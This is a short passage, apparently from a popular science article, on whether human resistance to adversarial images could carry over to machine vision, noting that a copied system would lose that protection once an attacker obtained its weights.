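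The distinction also matters to engineers who hope to copy human vision. Elsayed and colleagues point out that showing the brain resists a class of adversarial examples would prove that a machine could have a similar defence. But if people resist these examples mainly because attackers can't read their brains, an artificial copy would lose that protection as soon as an attacker obtained its weights.
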